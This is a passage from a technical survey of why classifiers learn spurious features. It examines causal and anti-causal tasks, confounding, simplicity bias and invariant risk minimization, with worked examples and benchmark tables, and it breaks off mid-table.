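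Where the principle holds, the two directions of prediction behave differently. In the causal direction, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the mechanism itself, so it stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. (A model fitted to limited data may still do badly on inputs that were rare in training.) In the anti-causal direction, the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and getting from it to a prediction takes Bayes' rule:

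$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{\sum_{y} P(X \mid y)\,P(y)}$$

The prediction a model should make depends on both the mechanism and how common each label is, so a change in either will usually change that prediction.

Anti-causal tasks seem to be common. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), this line of research began with the intuition that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be stable, but the researchers then noticed that many classifiers used effects to predict causes. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) claim that most machine-learning tasks are anti-causal. They add that running a mechanism backwards can be much harder than running it forwards, just as multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from their product is hard. They recommend giving the system a model of the forward mechanism,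 so that it can try out possible causes and check which of them reproduces the observed effect.

### From direction to shortcut

The argument that anti-causal data produce spurious features has four steps:

1. The label comes first and gives rise to the input, as a disease gives rise to shadows on an X-ray.
2. The environment also shapes the input, for example through a hospital's scanners and procedures.
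3. The probability of the label given the input therefore changes between environments.
4. A model fitted to one environment therefore absorbs cues that are unreliable in others.

*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) represents the first two steps as the graph $Y \to X \leftarrow E$, where $Y$ is a disease, $X$ is a chest X-ray and $E$ is the hospital's protocols.

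The probability that a patient with a given sign is sick can change even when the mechanism that produces the sign stays the same. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 95% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones at every hospital. One hospital X-rays 2,000 patients, half of them sick. The shadow appears in 950 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, so a patient who has it has a 95% chance of being sick. Another hospital also X-rays 2,000 patients, but only 5% of them are sick. The shadow appears in 95 of the 100 sick patients and 95 of the 1,900 healthy ones, so the chance is only 50%.

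The shadow is not a spurious feature, however, because it multiplies the odds of disease by 19 at both hospitals. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model without retraining it, as in Cho's COVID-19 example. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk. AUC depends only on this ranking, so a change in prevalence alone cannot lower it. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model had a lower AUC in Indiana, so unless that was chance, something other than prevalence must have been different there.

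A shortcut requires a cue whose own link to the disease varies. Suppose the first hospital uses a portable scanner, which leaves a visible trace on the image, for 99% of its sick patients and 1% of its healthy ones. The trace multiplies the odds of disease by 99, and its absence divides them by 99. Since the shadow changes the odds only by a factor of 19, the best prediction follows the trace whenever the two disagree. ERM would in effect learn to classify patients by scanner, and it would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a rule based on the shadow. If the model is then used at a hospital that scans half of its sick patients and half of its healthy ones with the portable scanner, it is right 50% of the time, while the shadow rule is still right 95% of the time.

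Correcting for prevalence would not help if half the patients are sick at both hospitals, because the change is in the mechanism that links the disease to the trace. The second step of the argument therefore has to claim more than that hospitals affect their images. In the graph $Y \to X \leftarrow E$, the hospital is independent of who is sick, so a metal token that only identified the hospital would carry no information about disease. The tokens in the pneumonia study were informative because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, which requires a further link between $E$ and $Y$.

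An anti-causal direction makes it possible for $P(Y \mid X)$ to change between environments, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable if the mechanism and the prevalence both stay the same.

### Which came first, the digit or the label?

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional graduate students, who disagree about whether the label causes the input in the most familiar tasks. Irma cites Schölkopf's view that digit recognition is anti-causal, because the writer's intention produced the pixels. Eric replies that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal, because annotators choose labels by looking at the pixels, and the model's task is to imitate them. Researchers often have several people label each image so that the label hardly depends on who assigned it. If annotators label in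 the same way everywhere, $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable and ordinary training has a good chance of success.

Irma accepts this and thinks it explains why ERM works as well as it does. But she points out that some labels do not come from the input. For example, an X-ray may be labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The biopsy result depends on the tumor, which also shaped the image, so this task is anti-causal.

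In a dataset of handwritten digits, either the label or the image can come first. If researchers ask people to write a 7 and record the request as the label, the label came first. If they collect digits from old envelopes and ask people to read them, the image came first, even though the images might look the same in both cases. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, therefore defines the causal direction of a task by how researchers collected the data.

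For a clearly written digit, the causal direction makes little difference. If an image leaves no doubt about its label, $P(Y \mid X)$ is 0 or 1, and a change in how common the digits are does not change it. Direction matters for ambiguous inputs, such as a faint shadow on a lung. If the label is a biopsy result, the right prediction depends on how common the disease is, but if the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, the right prediction is whatever the radiologist would write. The second task is stable if annotators label the same way everywhere, as Eric's condition requires. Radiologists who see a lot of the disease may report it more readily, which would violate that condition.

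Known shortcuts occur in both causal and anti-causal tasks. COVID-19 labels usually rest on a laboratory test, so detecting the disease on X-rays is an anti-causal task. But people labeled the animals in camera-trap pictures from the pictures themselves, which makes that task causal by Eric's reasoning, and Beery and colleagues' network still did much worse at new locations. Eric acknowledges that ERM can perform poorly even in a causal task if there is too little data or if the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones.

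### The direction of language datasets

Jin and colleagues sorted common language tasks by causal direction. They treated one text or fact as the cause of another if it existed first and someone produced the other in response to it.

| Task | What came first | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing an article | The article | Causal |
| Judging the sentiment of a review | The writer's opinion | Anti-causal |
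| Answering questions in the Natural Questions dataset | The question, typed into a search engine | Causal |
| Answering questions in the SQuAD dataset | The answer, in a passage that annotators then wrote questions about | Anti-causal |
| Translating English into Spanish | Either one, depending on which text is the original | Mixed |

Two datasets for the same task can thus have opposite directions, and developers often pool them without noticing.

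If mechanisms and inputs are independent in language too, describing the causes, and then the effects given the causes, should take fewer bits than describing them in the reverse order. Jin and colleagues tested this on six sets of translated sentences whose original language they knew, and found the expected pattern in five. For example, English originals and their Spanish translations took 2,080 kilobits in the causal order and 2,427 in the reverse order. The exception was a set of French originals translated into English.

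Causal direction should also affect whether unlabeled data helps. Unlabeled examples of $X$ can improve a predictor only if the distribution of $X$ contains information about $P(Y \mid X)$, and the principle rules this out when $X$ causes $Y$. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues made this prediction and checked it against published results on datasets they had sorted into causal and anti-causal by their own judgment. In one collection of regression tasks, unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven anti-causal datasets but usually made little difference on the nine causal ones. Jin and colleagues later found the same pattern in published language studies, with an average gain of 1.70 points in 50 anti-causal cases and 0.04 in 55 causal ones.

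They also looked at domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a trained model using a small labeled dataset from the new setting. This should work better in the causal direction, where the mechanism carries over. The average gain was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anti-causal ones. But results varied widely within each group, and Jin and colleagues caution that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others.

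These findings are good evidence that causal direction has detectable effects in real data, but much weaker evidence about spurious features. A gain from adaptation shows how much a model improved once it had data from the new domain, but not how badly it did before or which cues it was using. A large gain might even mean that the original model had failed badly.

### Confounding, selection and hidden causes

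Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues limited their analysis to one cause and one effect with no hidden common causes. Outside that setting, spurious features can arise whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

A confounder is a third variable that influences both the cue and the label:

$$\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{confounder} \to \text{label}$$

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe film reviews in which the word "Titanic" predicts a positive label. Search engines may return mostly positive reviews of famous films, so a film's fame affects both which title appears and whether the collected reviews are positive. Replacing "Titanic" with another title would not change what the reviewer thought. The pneumonia data have the same structure, with the hospital as the confounder of the token and the disease. Zech and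 colleagues removed the link between hospital and disease by balancing the pneumonia rates between hospitals.

Joshi and colleagues contrast "Titanic" with "not", which affects the meaning of a sentence and so its label. Researchers often list negation words among spurious features because models rely on them too heavily. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about such words from a model's internal representation, its performance fell considerably. The shortcut here is a causal feature that the model uses without adjusting enough for context.

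Selection creates a correlation through the way examples get into the dataset:

$$\text{cue} \to \text{inclusion in the dataset} \leftarrow \text{label}$$

Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and green pastures to selection. Suppose that cows and camels each spend half their time in pasture and half in desert, and that someone assembling a dataset keeps 90% of the pictures that show an animal in the landscape people associate with it, but only 10% of the others. In the resulting dataset, 90% of the cows are in pasture and 90% of the camels are in desert, even though species and landscape are unrelated in this imagined world. Gathering ten times as many pictures in the same way would not change these percentages.

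*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains that even a purely causal task can become unstable if some causes are missing from the data. Suppose that a lung disease develops in 10% of smokers who don't work in a mine and 30% of those who do, and that the data record smoking but not occupation. A smoker's risk is then 20% in a region where half the smokers are miners, but 10% in a region without mines. Smoking is a cause of the disease, and smoking and mining produce it in the same way in both regions, but the probability of disease given smoking differs.

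A defender of the anti-causal account could widen it to include some of these cases. Kilbertus and colleagues note that confounded tasks resemble anti-causal ones in some ways, and Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues grouped the two when testing their prediction about unlabeled data. But if "anti-causal" covers every task in which the input and label are linked by something other than the input's influence on the label, the claim that spurious features come from anti-causal data nearly restates what many statisticians mean by "spurious".

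### Shortcuts when a reliable feature is enough

The shortcut in the scanner example improved predictions at the training hospital, but many shortcuts have no such benefit. A cow's shape is enough to identify it, so the landscape adds nothing when the animal is clearly visible, and the best possible predictor on the training pictures would ignore the landscape. Causal direction cannot explain why networks use it anyway.

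Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this puzzle with tasks made as easy as possible. The reliable features determine the label completely, a simple linear rule can separate the classes, and the spurious feature takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature. They traced this reliance to two kinds of imbalance in the training data.

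The first is geometric. Many different rules can classify all the training examples correctly. Given enough time, training a linear classifier by gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to reduce the loss, leads to the max-margin rule. This is the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every example a score of at least 1 in favor of the right answer. In real image data, separating many examples by their reliable features takes larger weights than separating a few. It can therefore be cheaper to use the landscape for the many typical pictures and to fit shape only well enough to handle the few exceptions. If $r$ is the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples, then the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ on a spurious feature with values of $+1$ and $-1$ satisfies

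$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

When the exceptions need only 1% as much weight as the full set, $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.8, which is enough for a misleading landscape to make a typical correct answer wrong. $w_{\text{sp}}$ has to be close to zero if there are so many exceptions that $r$ is close to 1.

The other imbalance is statistical and affects how training proceeds over time. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally, so a cue that is right in a share $p$ of them gains weight at a rate proportional to $2p-1$. Later steps reduce the cue's relative influence, but extremely slowly, in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after a training time $t$. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples in which the spurious feature was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies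 added no new information and left the geometry unchanged, but neural networks trained on the larger set relied more on the spurious feature. In these easy tasks, linear models without either imbalance did not fail.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 cases, each described by 300 numbers. One number always equaled the label, which was $+1$ or $-1$. Another, the shortcut, had the same sign as the label in 90% of cases and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training case correctly, but it scored below 40% on test cases where the shortcut matched the label's sign only 10% of the time. A model that used only the reliable number would have scored perfectly on both sets.

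The model favored the shortcut because its larger scale let a weight of 0.1 on it have as much effect as a weight of 1 on the reliable number. The shortcut was wrong in about 100 training cases, which the model fitted by memorizing their noise. New cases have different noise, so the model was right on only about 30% of the test cases where the shortcut was wrong.

Puli and colleagues then changed the loss function to push all cases toward the same margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to have smaller margins on examples where the shortcut fails, so equal margins favor the reliable feature. They tested four such loss functions on standard datasets, without telling the algorithm what the shortcut was or using that information to choose between models. The figures below are accuracies on the group of examples where the model did worst, such as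 waterbirds photographed on land.

| What the model predicts | Shortcut | Ordinary loss | Equal-margin losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a celebrity is blond | Gender | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird | Background | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Whether an online comment is toxic | Mentions of demographic groups | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

This is a substantial improvement, and it required neither a causal graph nor data from several environments. It does assume that some feature of the input is enough to identify the label, which is reasonable for hair color but not for many diagnoses.

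A cue can also be easy to learn because the rule for using it is simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made composite images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled among the images, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference, so the networks had used only the digits. In another experiment with artificial data, the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy and more complex ones could give 100%, yet the networks relied only on the simplest.

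Experiments like these mostly use artificial or partly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general definition of a "feature", which makes it hard to tell which features a network favors in ordinary photographs. The results also depend on the setup. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) found that networks trained in the ordinary way on an easy task did not rely on the shortcut until about 99% of the examples came from the source in which it worked. Their examples had only two coordinates, so the networks did not have many noise features to use for memorizing exceptions, which may be why the results differ from those of Puli and colleagues. Larger networks relied less on the shortcut when the true rule was complicated, but more on the shortcut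 when the reliable feature could not determine every label, especially if there were few counterexamples.

Research from 2026 has begun to specify when training prefers the shortcut. In the model analyzed in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network learns the spurious feature first if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and reliable features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious one is right. If it is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the reliable feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a preference for the shortcut in a task where the label depends on whether two features agree.

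The training algorithm also affects how much a model relies on spurious features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares standard gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns features at more even rates. The task was to recognize digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and gradient descent concentrated on it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

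*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers an explanation of how the amount of data affects which features a model learns. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule fails. A simple shortcut has a short description but needs a correction for every exception. As the dataset grows, the corrections accumulate, and eventually a longer but more accurate rule gives a shorter total. More data can therefore eliminate a simple shortcut, but it can also lead the model to learn a complicated cue that is just as unreliable, so a smaller dataset sometimes gives a more robust model. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the order this account predicts.

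### How much of the argument survives

The anti-causal argument fails as a general explanation of spurious features, because selection can create them in causal tasks and training can favor them even when they add no information. It better explains spurious features in particular tasks, chiefly medical ones in which the label comes from a laboratory test or biopsy and the diagnosis is uncertain from the image alone. Even in those tasks, the argument needs evidence that the link between the disease and the cue differs between hospitals.

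The direction of a task still affects which remedy is suitable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) restates a theorem by Veitch and colleagues (2021) about predictors whose output would stay the same if someone changed only the cue. In an anti-causal task, the scores of such a predictor must be unrelated to the cue among cases with the same label. In a causal task where the cue and the label share a confounder but there is no selection, the scores must be unrelated to the cue across all cases. Applying the second condition to an anti-causal task could seriously harm a model's predictions. For example, a pneumonia model would have to give the same distribution of scores at a hospital where the disease is common as at one where it is rare.

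The shadow on the X-ray is similarly difficult for algorithms that search for stable relations. Patients with the shadow had a 95% chance of disease at one hospital and 50% at the other, so a method such as invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with the same $P(Y \mid X)$ everywhere, could reject the shadow along with the scanner's trace.

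## Invariance across environments

Invariance-seeking training methods, such as invariant risk minimization, try to find reliable features without a causal graph. They assume that a change of environment usually disturbs only some mechanisms. If a feature's relation to the label holds through many such changes, the feature may well be a cause of the label.

### Why the cause keeps its coefficient

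In the lung example, the variables in Arjovsky and colleagues' equations stand for exposure to smoke ($X_1$), severity of disease ($Y$) and coughing ($X_2$). The noise variance $\sigma^2$ determines how much exposure varies between patients and how much severity varies among patients with the same exposure. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another, and an analyst at each fits least-squares regressions, which choose the weights that minimize mean squared error.

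| Features used | Weights | At $\sigma^2 = 10$ | At $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Coughing | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Exposure and coughing | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

When exposure is the only feature, its weight is 1 at both hospitals, because severity equals exposure plus noise no matter how much either varies. The weight on coughing depends on how much of the variation in coughing comes from the disease. Coughing has its own noise, with a variance of 1 at both hospitals, so it predicts severity better where severity varies more.

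An analyst who knew nothing about lungs could see from this table that exposure has the more stable relation to severity. Pooling the data would hide this, because with equal amounts of data from the two hospitals, ERM puts a weight of 1/16 on exposure and 15/16 on coughing. Minimizing the error at whichever hospital has the larger error would not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this kind of training is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the errors across environments. In the lung example, coughing gets a weight of at least 0.909 however the two hospitals are weighted.

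The weights on coughing differ only slightly between the hospitals, but the regressions that use coughing can fail badly elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment in which $X_2$, here coughing, is always a million, as might happen if a recording device broke. With the first hospital's weights, the regression on coughing alone then predicts a severity of about 952,000, and the regression on both features predicts about 909,000. Most patients' severity is between −10 and 10. The mean squared errors of these two regressions are about $9 \times 10^{11}$ and $8 \times 10^{11}$, while the error of the regression on exposure is still 10.

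### Worst-case error and direct causes

A predictor that puts any weight on coughing has unbounded worst-case error, because an intervention can always make $X_2$ larger. So does a predictor that puts a weight other than 1 on exposure. If the weight is 0.9 and exposure is a million, the prediction is off by about 100,000. Always predicting zero also fails, because severity rises with exposure. The only linear predictor with bounded error puts a weight of 1 on exposure and none on coughing.

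Arjovsky and colleagues state a general version of this result. It covers every environment that interventions can produce, as long as three conditions hold:

- The causal graph still has no loops.
- The expected value of the label, given its direct causes, stays the same.
- The variance of the label around that expected value stays within a finite range.

A predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error across all these environments if and only if it predicts the expected value of the label given the label's direct causes. This predictor is also the one that is invariant across all the environments. The inputs must therefore include all the direct causes, or at least enough information to recover them.

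This equivalence lets analysts use invariance in place of causal knowledge, because they can measure invariance without knowing what causes what. But the equivalence concerns invariance across every possible environment, and analysts have data from only a few. Much of the later dispute is about whether a few are enough.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. For every possible set of features, the procedure tests whether a regression of the label on those features has the same weights and the same spread of errors in every environment. It then returns only the features that belong to all the sets that pass:

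$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S$$

A variant of the lung example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the unexplained part of severity has a variance of 10 at both hospitals, but exposure has a variance of 10 at the first and 20 at the second. The empty set fails the test because severity varies more at the second hospital. Coughing alone fails because its weight is 0.952 at the first hospital and 0.968 at the second. Exposure alone passes, but so do exposure and coughing together, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11 at both hospitals, because the disease produces coughing in the same way at each. Exposure is the only feature in both of the sets that pass, so the procedure correctly returns exposure.

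If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every feature the procedure returns is a direct cause. This holds because the procedure tests the set of true direct causes, and whenever that set passes, the features common to all passing sets must belong to it. The analyst does not need to know what differs between the environments, but none of the differences may be an intervention on the label itself. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden variable influences both the label and the features.

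The procedure often returns nothing. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the intersection is empty. The same happens if two hospitals differ only in whether they hand out cough medicine, because severity then has the same distribution at both. In the original lung example, where the noise in severity also differs between the hospitals, every set fails, including the correct one. Arjovsky and colleagues designed their method to tolerate such changes in noise.

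The number of sets also doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion. Images pose a more basic difficulty because the available variables are pixels, and a single pixel does not cause an animal to be a cow.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns its features from the data instead of choosing among given ones. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction:

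$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the total error, as in ERM. The constraint requires a single $w$ to be the best classifier for the features in each environment. If $\Phi$ passes on only exposure, $w = 1$ is best at both hospitals and the constraint holds. If $\Phi$ passes on only coughing, the best weight is 0.952 at one hospital and 0.976 at the other, so no single $w$ satisfies the constraint.

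Enforcing the constraint exactly is hard, because checking any $\Phi$ means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient measures how fast the error in an environment would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero if no such rescaling would reduce the error. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and setting it to zero gives ERM.

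In the lung example, the predictor that ERM learns from the pooled data has a total error of only about 1.9 over the two hospitals. But it incurs a penalty because it would do better with slightly smaller predictions at the first hospital and slightly larger ones at the second. Only two linear predictors have no penalty. One puts a weight of 1 on exposure and has a total error of 30, and the other always predicts zero and has a total error of 60. The penalty thus rules out any predictor that uses coughing, and the error term then favors the exposure predictor over the zero one. However, the penalty's weight $\lambda$ must be large, since the exposure predictor scores better than the pooled one only when $\lambda$ is above about 41.

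Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear problems, a predictor is invariant across all environments if it is invariant across enough training environments that differ sufficiently from one another. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear predictors such as neural networks.

### Colored MNIST

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on neural networks with Colored MNIST, an altered version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labeled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labeled 1, but a random 25% of the labels are then reversed, so the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Each image is also colored red or green. Color matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

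| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of the digit alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on color, which was the better cue in training. IRM largely ignored color, although the researchers specified only which environment each image came from. The grayscale model did even better, because its designers knew that color was the misleading cue and removed it.

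The result for IRM is less impressive than it looks. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM researchers trained networks with many random settings and picked the network that did best across all three environments, including the test environment. Someone facing a truly new environment could not do this. Choosing by accuracy on held-out training images would favor a network that relies on color, which is right for 85% of those images, over one that relies on the digit, which is right for only 75%.

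### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study problems in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have one that depends on the environment. They prove that, in the linear case, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environment-dependent features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses environment-dependent features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it instead.

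Several unstable cues can add up to one that looks stable. Suppose two cues on an X-ray, a trace left by the scanner and the style of a marker, are both linked to a disease. At one hospital the trace's link has a strength of 1 and the marker's a strength of 3, and at another hospital these strengths are swapped. If both cues are equally noisy, their sum has a strength of 4 at both hospitals, and the same classifier based on the sum is best at both. At a third hospital, where both links are reversed, the sum would mislead. Data from a third hospital with different strengths could reveal that the sum is unstable, but with a third unstable cue, a new combination could look stable across all three hospitals.

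Images may contain far more unstable cues than there are environments to train on. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only unstable cues can satisfy the invariance constraint and perform better in training than the best invariant predictor.

In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that uses the invariant features on nearly all inputs resembling the training data and behaves like ERM on everything else. Its penalty is tiny, so its value on the training objective is almost the same as that of a truly invariant predictor. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM and is wrong almost every time if the unstable cues have reversed there.

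This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize where each one lies. The environments in Colored MNIST do overlap, since both contain every digit in both colors. But if IRM is reliable only near its training environments, it offers little protection against the large shifts it was designed to handle.

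### The gap between the constraint and the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more environments would not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, digit and color. The digit predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, while color did so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They calculated what each method would learn from unlimited data, and its loss (half the mean squared error) in a test environment where color was right 10% of the time.

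| Method | Loss in the two training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the rescaling condition | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

As $\lambda$ grows, IRMv1 approaches the predictor in the last row, which does worse than ERM in the test environment. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, which follow the digit, so they differ only in confidence.

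The practical version fails because the rescaling condition is a single average for each environment, so errors can cancel. The predictor in the last row is slightly too confident when digit and color agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling all its predictions up or down would help with one group and hurt with the other by the same amount. The chosen predictor stays the same no matter how many environments are added in which color is right more than 72% of the time.

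Networks trained with IRMv1 and ERM on a version of Colored MNIST with these rates had about the same test loss. The calculation had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse than ERM, but it only lost the advantage IRM had in the original experiment.

Kamath and colleagues describe two further problems:

- Two predictors can both be truly invariant but have different errors. IRM chooses the one with the lower training error, which may do worse in new environments.
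- In a finite sample, every rate is slightly off, so there may be no exactly invariant predictor. When they shifted the rates in three training environments by at most half a percentage point, the rescaling condition left only the predictor that always outputs zero.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, suspected that inconsistent comparisons had made new methods look better than they were. They built DomainBed, a testbed that gives every method the same networks, data and number of attempts to find good settings. They compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, on seven image datasets, each time training on all but one of a dataset's environments and testing on the one left out. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

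They also compared three ways of choosing a method's settings, which give quite different results for IRM. The camera-trap column below uses Beery and colleagues' wildlife images.

| How they chose the settings | Method | Colored MNIST | Camera traps | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training environments | ERM | 52.0% | 47.2% | 67.0% |
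| | IRM | 51.8% | 47.9% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy when leaving out each training environment in turn | ERM | 34.2% | 46.2% | 63.8% |
| | IRM | 36.3% | 44.0% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy on images from the test environment | ERM | 58.5% | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| | IRM | 70.2% | 50.9% | 69.2% |

IRM was much better than ERM on Colored MNIST, but only when its settings were chosen using the test environment. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules for choosing settings. The conclusion was the same in a later version of the comparison, which covered 14 methods.

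This is strong evidence against assuming that an invariance penalty will help with an ordinary image problem, but weaker evidence about the principle. Many of the shifts in DomainBed are changes of style, as when a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognize sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons. An invariance penalty discourages a network from relying on cues whose link to the label varies between the training environments, so it has nothing to penalize when there are no such cues.

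The ERM baseline also used some causal knowledge. Except on the two datasets of digits, the researchers randomly cropped and flipped the training images, changed their colors and turned some of them gray, which they describe as removing features. Changing the colors at random makes a network less sensitive to color. This helps only if color isn't what makes something a dog or a chair, and people made that judgment. The researchers didn't change the colors on Colored MNIST, where doing so would have removed the spurious correlation that the dataset tests.

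### Results from 2026

Six years later, Colored MNIST is still hard for most methods when researchers can't use the test environment to choose settings. In *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) report accuracy in the environment with reversed colors, with settings chosen on held-out training images. ERM reaches 10.0%, IRM reaches 10.2%, and none of the 12 other established methods exceeds 10.5%. Their own method reaches 76.0%, which is about the highest accuracy possible from the digits alone.

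It assumes that a hidden variable influences both the input and the label. In its example, people on several panels answer moral questions. The kinds of people who answer a given question differ between panels, but each kind answers it the same way on every panel. A predictor therefore has to guess what kind of person is answering on a given panel, and then how that kind of person would answer.

After ordinary training, the algorithm searches for possible new environments that fit these assumptions and the training data, but where the current classifier does badly. It then adjusts the classifier to do as well as possible in the worst of these environments, and repeats both steps.

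The result shows that the failure on Colored MNIST can be avoided, even without access to the test environment. But the improvement comes from stronger assumptions about how the data arise, and Jalaldoust and Bareinboim stress that nobody can tell from training data alone which mechanisms will stay the same. Their guarantee also requires the new environment to meet a condition that nobody can check in advance. They describe their results on two more realistic image datasets only as competitive.

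Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, object that an invariant feature can still be useless or spurious, for instance if all the training images went through the same processing. They divide a network's internal representation into segments and exchange segments between images. A segment scores well if replacing it usually makes the prediction wrong and replacing all the other segments usually leaves the prediction right. They report consistent improvements in new environments.

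But the exchanges measure which features the classifier relies on, and it can rely on a shortcut that works in every training environment. Epic's sepsis model picked up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. If a segment carried that information, replacing it would make many predictions wrong, so the segment could score well at every hospital.

### Choosing the constraint

IRM requires the label to have the same relation to the features in every environment. Other methods require the features to have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or among cases with the same label. The way the data were generated determines which of these conditions a reliable feature satisfies.

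Suppose that digits from 5 to 9 are "large" and that a "high" label goes with them 75% of the time. In one version of the task, annotators label existing digits, and 50% of the digits are large in one environment and 80% in another. In the other version, researchers give people labels and ask them to write matching digits, and 50% of the labels are high in one environment and 80% in another. The table gives the figures for both environments in each version.

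| What has to match | Label follows digit | Digit follows label |
|---|---|---|
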